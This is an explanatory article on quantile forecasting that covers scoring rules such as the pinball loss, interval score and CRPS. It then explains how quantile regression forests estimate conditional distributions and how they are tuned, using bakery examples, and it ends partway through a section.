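# Conditional quantile forecasts from random forests and temporal convolutional networks

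## What is a quantile forecast, and how is it scored?

A quantile forecast predicts the value that an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's sales or next week's river level, will stay below with a stated probability. An ordinary forecast gives one number without a probability, whereas several quantile forecasts together describe how widely the outcome might vary. Quantile forecasts matter most where an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. *Beyond Point Forecasts*, a survey by Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026), mentions hospitals planning capacity, operators balancing a power grid and banks managing risk. The econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett proposed quantile regression, the classical way of estimating quantiles from data, in 1978. Two newer methods are quantile regression forests, which consist of many decision trees, and neural networks such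 as DeepTCN, which apply filters to the past values of many related series. Forecasters use the same few scores to judge all these methods.

### Distributions, quantiles and intervals

Take a bakery that must decide tonight how many loaves to bake for tomorrow. The baker knows the day of the week, the weather forecast and recent sales. Call that information $x$ and tomorrow's demand $Y$. The conditional distribution function gives, for every number of loaves $y$, the probability that demand will not exceed it:

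$$F(y \mid x) = P(Y \le y \mid X = x)$$

The conditional quantile runs the other way, from a probability to a number. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, defines it at level $\tau$ as the smallest value at which the distribution function reaches $\tau$:

$$Q_\tau(x) = \inf\{y : F(y \mid x) \ge \tau\}$$

Suppose demand on a dry Friday is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 loaves. The quantile at level 0.5, the median, is 100, and the quantile at level 0.9 is 140. On a wet Monday the range might be 40 to 80, which puts the 0.9 quantile at 76. These quantiles are called conditional because they depend on what the baker knows, in this case the day and the weather.

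A point forecast is a single predicted value, usually the mean or the median. The mean has the smallest expected squared error and the median has the smallest expected absolute error, so the choice depends on the error measure. Businesses also like the absolute percentage error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2011) suggests that this is because they mostly forecast demand, sales or costs, which are never negative. For the dry Friday, however, the forecast with the smallest expected absolute percentage error is about 87 loaves, well below both the mean and the median of 100. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) advise caution with this measure for this reason in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

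Two quantiles form a prediction interval. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles for the dry Friday are 55 and 145, so the interval from 55 to 145 has a nominal level of 90%. The width of a prediction interval can vary a great deal from case to case. In data on next-day ozone levels, Meinshausen found that some days could be predicted five times more accurately than others.

### The pinball loss

The usual error measure for a quantile forecast $q$ at level $\tau$, once the outcome $y$ is known, is the pinball loss:

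$$\rho_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y > q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y \le q \end{cases}$$

If demand turns out to be 100 loaves, a forecast of 80 at level 0.9 is 20 too low, so its loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. A forecast of 120 at the same level is 20 too high, so its loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. This loss function suits a baker who loses nine times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold loaf. At level 0.5, the two weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

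The reason the loss singles out the true quantile lies in what happens when the forecast rises by a small amount. If demand is above the forecast, which has probability $1 - F(q)$, each extra loaf saves $\tau$. If demand is below it, which has probability $F(q)$, each extra loaf costs $1-\tau$. The expected change per loaf is therefore

$$(1-\tau)\,F(q) - \tau\,(1 - F(q)) = F(q) - \tau$$

Raising the forecast $q$ lowers the expected loss while $F(q)$ is smaller than $\tau$ and increases it once $F(q)$ is larger. The expected loss is therefore smallest where $F(q) = \tau$, which is the definition of the quantile. For the dry Friday at level 0.9, the expected loss is 12.5 for a forecast of 100, 5.0 for 130, 4.5 for 140 and 5.0 for 150.

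This holds only on average. If demand is 100, the forecast of 100 has a loss of 0 and the correct forecast of 140 has a loss of 4, so a fair comparison needs many outcomes.

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they really believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that the pinball loss is proper and remains so if one first transforms outcomes and forecasts by any non-decreasing function, such as the logarithm. The pinball loss is therefore one of a family of proper scores for quantiles, and it is the one that measures errors in loaves, without any transformation.

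### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals, and it should be about 90% for 90% intervals. Similarly, about nine outcomes in ten should fall at or below the 0.9 quantile forecast. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

Calibration is not hard to achieve. A baker who ignores the weather and forecasts the range of last year's sales every night will have roughly the right coverage over a year, but the intervals will be too wide to be of much use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An "ideal"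 forecaster knew $\mu$ each time. A "climatological" forecaster knew only the overall distribution of outcomes and issued the same forecast in every round. The 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological forecaster, but their average widths were 3.29 and 4.65.

The two differ in sharpness, the narrowness of the intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration, a rule that most of the later literature follows. Calibration has to come first because an interval that shrinks to a single number is perfectly sharp, however far that number is from the outcome.

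### Average coverage and coverage in each situation

The climatological forecaster's 90% interval runs from −2.33 to 2.33 in every round. In rounds where $\mu$ is 0, it contains 98% of outcomes. In rounds where $\mu$ is 2, it contains 63%. The surplus and the shortfall cancel, and the average looks right. Average coverage (the literature calls it marginal) is the share over all cases. Conditional coverage is stricter, because it requires the nominal share in every situation $x$ separately:

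$$P\big(l(x) \le Y \le u(x) \mid X = x\big) = 1 - \alpha$$

Here $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval, and $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes allowed to fall outside it, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The true conditional quantiles satisfy this equation for every $x$, while many other intervals satisfy it only on average over $x$.

Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 forecasts. Intervals from the true conditional quantiles had 95.01% coverage and an average width of 4.00. A single fixed interval used for every forecast had 95.08% coverage and a width of 5.45. A third, perverse kind had the smallest possible average width for its coverage, with 94.98% coverage and a width of 3.79. It shrank to a single point whenever uncertainty was greatest, so its allowed misses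 fell in the hardest cases.

Someone who measured calibration by average coverage and then chose the sharpest forecast would choose the third interval. The rule of maximizing sharpness subject to calibration can therefore fail when the calibration check is too weak. Gneiting and colleagues constructed forecasts that pass one of the standard average tests of calibration but are sharper than the ideal forecaster's.

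Conditional coverage is hard to measure because most situations occur only once, so researchers group similar cases. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) studied next-day electricity prices in Great Britain. The 90% intervals of a standard benchmark model contained 89.3% of the hourly prices of 2025, the closest to nominal of any model in their study, but only 6% of the prices above £200 per megawatt-hour. Some shortfall is normal when cases are grouped by outcome, because even a perfect forecast misses more often among the highest prices. Conformalised quantile regression, which moves the ends of intervals by an amount estimated from past misses, guarantees coverage only on average, not in each situation.

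### The interval score

Since coverage and width can each mislead alone, forecasters often use a score that combines them. The interval score, or Winkler score, is the width of the interval plus a penalty for a miss in proportion to its distance:

$$IS_\alpha(l, u; y) = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so each loaf outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 loaves of width. The table shows the scores over five days for a cautious baker, who always quotes 60 to 140, and a bold one, who always quotes 85 to 115.

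| Demand | Score of 60–140 | Score of 85–115 |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 80 | 30 |
| 131 | 80 | 30 + 20 × 16 = 350 |
| 104 | 80 | 30 |
| 82 | 80 | 30 + 20 × 3 = 90 |
| 110 | 80 | 30 |
| Mean | 80 | 106 |

The cautious baker has the better score, though most of the difference comes from one busy day. If demand that day had been 121, the bold baker would still have missed on two of the five days, but with a mean of 66 would have had the better score. The score depends on how far the misses lie from the interval as well as on how many there are, and five days are far too few to rank the bakers.

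The interval score equals $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval. On the day with a demand of 131, the upper end of the bold baker's interval, 115, is a forecast at level 0.95 and has a loss of 0.95 × (131 − 115) = 15.2. The lower end, 85, is a forecast at level 0.05 and has a loss of 0.05 × (131 − 85) = 2.3. Twenty times their sum is 350, as in the table. Because the pinball loss is proper, the interval score is too. In the simulation by Gneiting and Raftery, it ranked the three intervals correctly, with scores of 9.55 for the true conditional quantiles, 10.64 for the interval that shrank to a point and 16.09 for the fixed one.

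Gneiting and Raftery reported those numbers with a minus sign because they treat scores as rewards. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work treats them as losses. Some authors also omit the factor $2/\alpha$, or a factor of two, so scores from different papers are often on different scales.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The interval score uses two quantile levels. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses all of them. It measures the gap between the forecast distribution function $F$ and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and it is also twice the pinball loss integrated over every level:

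$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}(z \ge y)\big)^2 dz = 2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y, Q_\tau\big)\, d\tau$$

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error, so point forecasts can be compared with full distributions. If the baker forecasts "anywhere from 50 to 150" loaves, the CRPS is 8.3 loaves when demand is 100 and 33.3 when demand is 150. A point forecast of 100 would have scored 0 and 50, respectively. In the simulation with the two forecasters, the ideal one had an average CRPS of 0.56 and the climatological one 0.78, a difference that did not show up in their coverage.

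Most quantile forecasts consist of a handful of levels, so a CRPS computed from them is an approximation. Agrawal and O'Sullivan use eleven levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, and say that their score is not the exact CRPS. If all levels have equal weight, those that lie close together count too much. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses five levels and weights each by its share of the range.

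The approximation is usually good enough for rankings. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022) found it very close with more than about 20 levels. Bracher and colleagues compared a 23-level version with the CRPS for 26 influenza models and found almost perfect agreement. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) found somewhat weaker agreement for 39 teams from a later influenza competition, where 16 teams kept the same rank and over half of all teams were within three places. However, the fuller distributions in that comparison were curves fitted to the same quantiles, so their tails were partly guesswork.

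The error grows in the tails. With the eleven levels of Agrawal and O'Sullivan, the baker's forecast of 50 to 150 scores 32.6 instead of 33.3 when demand is 150. When demand is 250, far above the forecast range, it scores 122.6 instead of 133.3. This happens because the grid leaves out the levels above 0.95, where a forecast that is much too low has its largest losses.

### Two routes to a quantile

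One way to forecast a quantile is to estimate the whole conditional distribution and read off the value at the required level. Meinshausen's quantile regression forest estimates this distribution by weighting past observations by their similarity to the new case, so one fitted forest supplies every level. The other way is to fix the levels in advance and fit a model by minimising its pinball loss on past data. Linear quantile regression does this, as do networks that output several quantiles. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that training on the pinball loss at the quantile levels that bound a set of intervals amounts to minimising a weighted sum of their interval scores, and approximately the CRPS. Models of the second kind therefore train on roughly the measure later used to judge them, while a forest's trees grow by the ordinary rules for predicting a mean.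 Direct training need not give better forecasts on new data. When Besher and colleagues ran a wide range of probabilistic methods on common tasks, no single approach was best throughout, and the preferred model could change depending on whether they looked at calibration, sharpness or accuracy.

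## How does a random forest estimate a whole distribution?

Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001 to predict averages and categories. In 2006, Meinshausen pointed out that a forest grown to predict an average also holds an estimate of the whole conditional distribution, which the standard algorithm discards. His quantile regression forest (QRF) grows the same trees and differs only in what it stores and how it uses the stored information.

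### Growing the trees

A regression tree sorts past cases into groups using yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the sun shone for more than five hours. Each question splits a group in two, and the final groups are called leaves. The answers for a new case lead to one leaf, and the tree predicts the average outcome of the past cases there.

The usual procedure for choosing the questions is CART, short for classification and regression trees. It tries every input and every cut point, and keeps the cut with the smallest squared error around the means of the two new groups, $L$ and $R$:

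$$\sum_{i \in L}(y_i-\bar y_L)^2+\sum_{i \in R}(y_i-\bar y_R)^2$$

Suppose a baker sold 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 cakes on days with 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 hours of sunshine. The squared errors around the overall mean sum to 587. A cut between the days with 15 and 20 sales lowers the sum to 213, and a cut between the days with 20 and 40 sales lowers it to 57. The tree therefore separates the busiest day first, then looks for further cuts among the other four days.

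A single tree is unstable. Removing the busiest day would move the first cut to between 15 and 20. A random forest averages many trees and makes them differ in two ways. Each tree grows on a bootstrap sample of $n$ random draws with replacement from the $n$ past cases, so some cases appear several times and about 37% never appear. At each split, the algorithm also considers only a random subset of the inputs. Meinshausen calls the size of this subset the algorithm's only tuning parameter and notes that results are usually close to the best over a wide range of values.

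The stopping rule varies more than the rest of the method. *A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (2019) describes a version that splits until no leaf holds more than a set number of cases. Meinshausen instead required more than 10 cases in every leaf in his experiments. In ranger, a fast forest package for the statistical language R, the default "minimal node size" for regression is 5, but Wright and Greenwell explain in its manual that this is the smallest group the program will try to split, so leaves can be smaller.

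### From a weighted mean to a distribution

The prediction of a forest is an average of averages, so it is also a weighted average of the past outcomes. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the leaf that a new case $x$ reaches in tree $t$. Each past case in that leaf gets an equal share of the tree's weight, and every other case gets nothing:

$$w_{i,t}(x)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\big(x_i\in \ell_t(x)\big)}{\#\{j: x_j\in \ell_t(x)\}}$$

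Averaging over the $k$ trees gives the forest weights, and the forest's prediction is the sum of the outcomes multiplied by these weights:

$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_{i,t}(x), \qquad \hat\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i$$

The weights add up to one and are large for past cases that often share a leaf with the new case. The forest therefore works like a nearest-neighbour method that learns from the data which inputs to use in measuring nearness.

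Meinshausen's step from here relies on the fact that a probability is also a mean. Give each outcome the value 1 if it is at most $y$ and 0 if it is larger. The mean of these ones and zeros is the probability of an outcome of at most $y$:

$$F(y\mid x)=E\big[\mathbf{1}(Y\le y)\mid X=x\big]$$

If the forest weights estimate the mean of $Y$ well, they may also estimate the mean of the indicator $1\{Y \le y\}$ well, for every $y$ at once. The algorithm has three steps.

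1. Grow $k$ trees as in an ordinary random forest, but record which past cases fall in each leaf, and not just their average.
2. Send the new case $x$ down every tree and compute the weights $w_i(x)$.
3. Add up the weights of all past outcomes that are at most $y$, for every $y$, and read off the quantiles:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}(y_i\le y), \qquad \hat Q_\tau(x)=\inf\{y:\hat F(y\mid x)\ge\tau\}$$

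Nothing in step 1 involves quantiles, so whether the cuts that suit the mean also suit the 0.95 quantile is an empirical matter.

### A worked example

The baker uses her five days of cake sales and a forest of three trees to forecast sales for a day with three hours of sunshine. In the first tree, this day shares a leaf with the days on which she sold 10 and 12 cakes, so each of those two days gets a weight of 1/2. In the second tree, it shares a leaf with the days on which she sold 12, 15 and 20, which get 1/3 each, and in the third with the days on which she sold 12, 15, 20 and 40, which get 1/4 each. The last column of the table gives the running total of the forest weights, starting from the top row.

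| Cakes sold | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest weight | Estimated $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 6/36 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 13/36 | 0.53 |
| 15 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/36 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 7/36 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/36 | 1.00 |

The weighted mean is 16.1 cakes, which is also the average of the three tree predictions (11, 15.7 and 21.8). The median is 12, the first value at which the last column reaches 0.5. The 0.9 quantile is 20 and the 0.95 quantile is 40. The same column gives a probability of about 8% that sales will exceed 20.

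The estimated distribution rises in a step at each past outcome, so every quantile forecast is a number of cakes the baker has sold before and can never exceed 40.

These weights have several variants. Ordinary forests average the cases in each tree's bootstrap sample, while Meinshausen's formula uses all the original cases that fall in the leaf, including those not used to grow the tree. If the first tree had drawn the 12-cake day twice and the 10-cake day once, the bootstrap weights in that leaf would be 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a version that pools all the leaves and weights each outcome by how often it appears in the pool. Of the nine pooled entries in the cake example, 12 appears three times, 15 and 20 twice each, and 10 and 40 once each, so the median rises to 15 and the 0.9 quantile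 to 40. Pooling gives more influence to trees with large leaves, whereas Meinshausen's version gives each tree the same total weight. The two agree if all the leaves are the same size.

### Why the quantiles cannot cross

Quantile crossing occurs when a forecast puts a lower quantile above a higher one, for example a 0.9 quantile of 130 loaves and a 0.95 quantile of 125. A QRF's quantiles cannot cross because they all come from one distribution function. Each quantile is the smallest $y$ at which that function reaches the quantile's level. The function never falls as $y$ grows, so it cannot reach 0.95 at a smaller $y$ than it reaches 0.9. Quantiles at different levels can be equal, as in the cake example, where all levels from 0.53 to 0.72 have the quantile 15.

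Most of the methods that Meinshausen compared with his forest fit a separate model for each quantile level, so their quantiles can cross. He suggests that growing a separate forest for each level might make the forecasts slightly more accurate, but it would take more computing and the quantiles could also cross.

Meinshausen's R package can also return, without refitting the forest, the conditional standard deviation, the probability that the outcome falls below any chosen value, or random draws from the distribution.

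### Does the estimate approach the truth?

Meinshausen proved that the method is consistent, which means that the error vanishes as the data grow. For every $x$, the largest gap between the estimated and the true distribution function goes to zero in probability:

$$\sup_{y}\,\big|\hat F(y\mid x)-F(y\mid x)\big|\;\to_p\;0 \qquad (n\to\infty)$$

The theorem requires independent observations and five further assumptions:

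- The inputs cover their whole range, with no region where data are vanishingly rare.
- As the data grow, each leaf holds a shrinking share of all cases but a growing number of them.
- At every split, each input has at least some fixed chance of selection, and each side keeps at least a fixed fraction of the cases.
- The distribution of the outcome changes smoothly with the inputs, so that similar cases have similar distributions.
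- The distribution function rises strictly with $y$. This is needed to get from the distribution to its quantiles. Strictly speaking, it rules out counts such as cakes.

The proof divides the error into two parts. Replace each past outcome by its own quantile level, $U_i = F(Y_i\mid X_i)$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the inputs were. The error is then

$$\hat F(y\mid x)-F(y\mid x)=\Big[\sum_i w_i(x)\mathbf{1}\big(U_i\le F(y\mid x)\big)-F(y\mid x)\Big]+\sum_i w_i(x)\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(U_i\le F(y\mid x_i)\big)-\mathbf{1}\big(U_i\le F(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

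The first bracket is sampling noise. It would be there even if all the past cases had the same distribution as the new one, because the forest averages a limited number of them. No weight can exceed one divided by the number of cases in the smallest leaf, so the noise shrinks toward zero as that number grows. In the cake example, the squared weights add up to 0.24, so the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of four observations.

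The other sum is the error from using past cases that differ slightly from the new one. Repeated cuts on every input narrow the leaves in every direction, so the past cases that carry weight get closer and closer to $x$. By the smoothness assumption, their distributions then converge to that of $x$. Larger leaves reduce the noise but increase the mismatch, and the assumption about leaf sizes lets both errors shrink together.

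Meinshausen names three gaps in this analysis. It does not distinguish useful inputs from irrelevant ones, so it cannot explain why forests seem to cope well with many irrelevant inputs. It gives no convergence rates, so it does not show how much data a good estimate needs. It also holds for any number of trees, even one, so it does not explain why a single tree performs far worse than a large forest in practice.

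Elie-dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2020), in *Random Forest Estimation of Conditional Distribution Functions and Conditional Quantiles*, later raised the more serious objection that the proof treats the weights as fixed numbers. In a real forest, the outcomes determine the cuts and the cuts determine the weights. For example, a day can end up in a leaf of its own because its sales were unusually high, and the first part of the proof leaves out this kind of dependence. They also find it unrealistic to require that every input have a fixed chance of selection at each split, since this forces cuts on uninformative inputs.

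Their own proof allows the weights to depend on the data and includes the bootstrap. It establishes a stronger form of convergence, almost sure convergence, for both the bootstrap weights and the original-sample weights. However, it requires leaves to grow slightly faster than the square root of the number of observations. A baker with a hundred times more data would need leaves more than ten times larger, whereas software usually fixes the minimum leaf size at 5 or 10.

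The proof also needs the distribution to become nearly constant within each leaf. Elie-dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps show that CART trees achieve this for a wide class of relationships, including sums and many products of functions of single inputs. They also give a counterexample. Suppose sales are high when temperature and sunshine are both above average or both below, and low when only one of them is. Then no single cut on either input separates high sales from low ones, so no cut improves the splitting criterion, even though the two inputs together strongly affect sales.

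### The original experiments

Meinshausen tested the method on five small data sets. He grew 1,000 trees for each forest, considered a third of the inputs at each split and did no tuning. He evaluated the models with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves in turn as the test set, and measured the pinball loss at seven quantile levels: 0.005, 0.025, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.975 and 0.995.

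The paper says there are four rival methods but lists five. Two are linear quantile regressions, with and without products of inputs as extra terms. The other three are single quantile regression trees, one fitting a constant in each leaf, one a linear function and one a quadratic function.

The forest was often significantly better than its rivals and was not significantly worse than any of them on any data set. Linear regression with the extra terms came close at moderate quantile levels, but the forest usually had the lower loss at the extremes. When Meinshausen added a randomly shuffled copy of every input, so that half of the inputs were pure noise, the forest's lead at the extremes grew.

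The results at the extreme quantile levels are less reliable than the rest. In a data set of 51 cases, the expected number of outcomes below the true 0.005 quantile is about 0.25. Even with 506 cases it is only about 2.5, so a couple of unusual cases can determine the result of the comparison.

Meinshausen also checked how many outcomes fell outside their 95% prediction intervals, where the target is 5%.

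| Data set | Outcome | Cases | Inputs | Outside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | house prices | 506 | 13 | 2.0% |
| Ozone | next-day ozone level | 366 | 12 | 3.5% |
| Abalone | age of shellfish | 500 | 8 | 3.4% |
| Big Mac | minutes of work needed to buy one | 69 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Fuel | petrol mileage by US state | 51 | 5 | 9.8% |

He concluded that about 95% of outcomes fell inside the intervals, as expected. This conclusion doesn't fit Boston Housing well, where only 10 of 506 outcomes fell outside and about 25 would be expected. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the intervals were too wide. The Fuel data looks worse, with 9.8% of outcomes outside, but it is weaker evidence because that is only 5 of 51 states. Correct intervals would miss at least that many about one time in nine.

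### Forecasting a time series

The algorithm does not involve time, so to forecast a series, we first turn it into a table in which each row pairs some inputs with one outcome. For the baker, the row for a Tuesday might contain Monday's sales, sales on the previous Tuesday, average sales over the past month, the day of the week and the sunshine forecast. The outcome is that Tuesday's sales. Past values used as inputs are called lagged inputs. The forest then gives high weight to past days that followed a similar stretch of sales.

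The inputs to a forecast several days ahead may include only what the baker knows on the day of the forecast. For sales three days ahead, the most recent sales figure in the row must be at least three days older than the outcome. One common solution is to grow a separate forest for each horizon (the number of steps ahead), so a week of daily forecasts takes seven forests. Another is to put the rows for all horizons into one table, add the horizon as an input and grow a single forest on seven times as many rows. A single forest is simpler to manage, but it works only if the trees split on the horizon. If they rarely do, their leaves mix forecasts for tomorrow with forecasts for next week, and the intervals are too wide for the near future and too narrow for the distant one.

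Both solutions give a separate distribution for each day and no information about how sales on different days are related. The 0.9 quantile of a week's total sales is not the sum of the seven daily 0.9 quantiles, because seven very good days in a row are much rarer than one. A baker who orders flour once a week would do better to grow a forest with the weekly total as the outcome.

Time series also break the assumption that observations are independent. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) warn that autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own past, may invalidate methods and theorems that need this assumption. Autocorrelation also makes some error estimates too optimistic. Forest software often uses the out-of-bag check, which tests each case on the trees that were not trained on it, but in a daily series those trees were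 usually trained on the days just before and after. Training on the past and forecasting a later period is a fairer test. Meinshausen's only forecasting example, next-day ozone, instead uses cross-validation, which also trains on days after the test days.

### Memory, running time and the sampling shortcut

An ordinary forest needs to store only one average per leaf, while a quantile regression forest (QRF) has to store which cases each leaf contains. With 100,000 observations and 500 trees, the QRF stores 50 million entries. If the leaves hold ten cases on average, the ordinary forest stores 5 million averages.

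Prediction is also slower, because for each new case the ordinary forest averages 500 numbers, while the QRF collects about 5,000 past outcomes with their weights and sorts them to find the quantiles. Dewolf and colleagues call this inefficiency the method's main drawback. The documentation of sklearn-quantile's *RandomForestQuantileRegressor*, an exact version in Python, describes it as rather slow for large data sets and recommends a sampled approximation above 10,000 observations.

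As a shortcut, Meinshausen's own R package stores only one past outcome, picked at random, for each leaf of each tree. For a new case, it takes the stored value from the leaf the case falls into in each tree and computes quantiles from these values with equal weights. Elie-dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps noted in 2020 that this differs from the published algorithm, and the package's manual of July 2026 still describes the same storage. Zillow's *Fitting and Predicting*, a guide to a Python package, also gives one random value per leaf as the default. Users can keep all values instead, but according to the guide this can make the model much larger.

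Storing only one random case per leaf adds noise but no systematic error. Every case in a leaf has the same chance of being stored, and that chance equals its weight in the exact method, so the two estimated distributions are identical when averaged over the random picks. With 500 trees, the noise in an estimated probability of 0.9 has a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points, and it shrinks as the number of trees grows. The noise affects forecasts more in the far tails. On average, only two or three of 500 stored values lie above the 0.995 quantile, so the forecast at that level depends on very few random picks.

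Dewolf and colleagues write that such approximations have given considerably worse predictions, but the only source they cite is a GitHub issue about slow predictions in a different package. The calculation above suggests that the loss of accuracy should be small for moderate quantile levels and large forests. A user who needs extreme quantiles has good reason to store all the values, or at least to grow many more trees.

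The package also calculates quantiles differently from the formula. According to the release notes of quantregForest (2026), it uses "type-7" quantiles, which interpolate between neighbouring values. If the three trees in the cake example had stored 12, 15 and 20, the 0.9 quantile would be 20 by the formula and 19 in the package. With hundreds of trees, the difference is usually negligible. The same release made the package faster without changing its results, mainly by sorting the stored values for all new cases in one operation.

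## When are forest quantiles wrong, and what corrects them?

The consistency theorems describe what happens as the data grow without limit. With a few hundred or a few thousand cases, a forest's quantiles can be clearly wrong because of the tree settings, the rule for choosing splits, the way the forest combines its trees, or its inability to return outcomes that aren't in its training data.

### Leaf size and the number of inputs tried

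Large leaves can make prediction intervals too wide by mixing unlike cases. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 loaves on wet days and from 100 to 150 on dry days. The correct 90% interval for each kind of day is 45 loaves wide. A leaf that holds both kinds in equal numbers gives an interval from 55 to 145 for both. This interval still contains 90% of outcomes on either kind of day, but it is twice as wide as necessary.

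Very small leaves have the opposite effect. If a leaf holds five similar days, its 0.1 quantile is the lowest of the five sales figures and its 0.9 quantile is the highest. A sixth similar day is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it falls between those two figures only 67% of the time, instead of 80%. A forest reduces this problem by pooling leaves from many trees, but with few trees the pooled distribution is still uneven. If all the inputs are considered at every split, the trees also resemble one another, and their pooled leaves contain mostly the same few days.

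Berkowitz, Altman and Loughin (2025), in *Targeted tuning of random forests for quantile estimation and prediction intervals*, found that the number of inputs tried had a large effect on the bias when the minimum node size was small, and a much smaller effect when it was large. They simulated 108 scenarios, which differed in the number of cases (300 to 2,500), the number and type of inputs, the strength of the signal and how many inputs carried it. The outcome was always normal with a constant standard deviation of 1.2. Because they knew the true distribution, they could calculate how often outcomes would fall below each forecast quantile.

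About 10% of outcomes should fall below a correct 0.1 quantile forecast. With the default parameters, which try a third of the inputs at each split and stop splitting nodes of fewer than five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the average error included zero in only 37 of the 108 settings. Conventional tuning, which minimises the squared error of the mean forecast, did worse, and the confidence interval included zero in only 30 settings. This tuning usually put the 0.1 quantile too high and, by symmetry, the 0.9 quantile too low, which makes prediction intervals too narrow.

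Their remedy is to tune on a different measure, the quantile coverage loss:

$$\hat{L}_\tau(\theta)=\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(y_i\le \hat q_\tau(x_i)\big)-\tau\right|$$

Here $\theta$ is the pair of tuning parameters, and $\hat q_\tau(x_i)$ is the out-of-bag quantile, which uses only the trees that did not train on case $i$. For each quantile level, the procedure tries a grid of values for $\theta$ and keeps the one with the smallest loss. With this tuning, the confidence interval included zero in 95 settings. Choosing $\theta$ using the true distribution raised that number only to 97. At the median, all the methods had similar coverage, and Berkowitz and colleagues see no need to tune there.

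This loss measures only average coverage. A forest whose trees never split would forecast the whole range of past sales every night and still have a loss near zero. The study's grid stopped at a minimum node size of 40, which limits this risk, and the errors in individual cases were about as small as with default settings. A user who tries much larger nodes should also check the pinball loss.

To build an 80% interval, Berkowitz and colleagues fit a forest for each setting in the grid. They try every pairing of a lower end from one forest with an upper end from another and keep the narrowest that covers at least 80% of outcomes. The table compares this method with a default forest and with a simpler interval that puts the same margin, taken from past out-of-bag errors, around every point forecast.

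| 80% interval | Mean coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest | 80.3% | 3.5 points | 3.65 |
| Forest tuned on coverage | 79.8% | 2.0 points | 3.58 |
| Point forecast with fixed margin | 80.0% | 1.7 points | 3.51 |

The default forest looks fine on average because its errors in different data sets cancel. Tuning makes coverage steadier and the intervals slightly narrower, though the ideal width here is 3.08. The fixed margin does well because the simulated spread is constant, so this comparison cannot show a forest's main advantage, that its intervals can widen and narrow. Using separate forests for the two ends also removes the guarantee that quantiles do not cross, which matters if the levels are close together.

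Even with the best tuning, a substantial bias remained when the signal was strong and all ten continuous inputs were important. Increasing the number of cases from 2,500 to 50,000 reduced it by only about 0.3 percentage points. Trees approximate a slope with steps, and a slope in ten directions needs a very large number of steps.

### Inputs that change only the spread

Ordinary trees look for cuts that separate means. Suppose an outcome always has mean 0, but its standard deviation is 1 in one half of the cases and 3 in the other, depending on a single input. The true 0.95 quantiles are 1.64 and 4.93. The average squared error is 5 before a cut between the halves and (1 + 9)/2 = 5 after it, so the cut has no more appeal than one on an irrelevant input. A forest that never separates the two halves estimates a 0.95 quantile of about 3.85 for both, the value at which

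$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(q)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi(q/3)=0.95$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The 90% interval from −3.85 to 3.85 then contains nearly all outcomes in the calm half and 80% in the volatile half, which average out to 90%.

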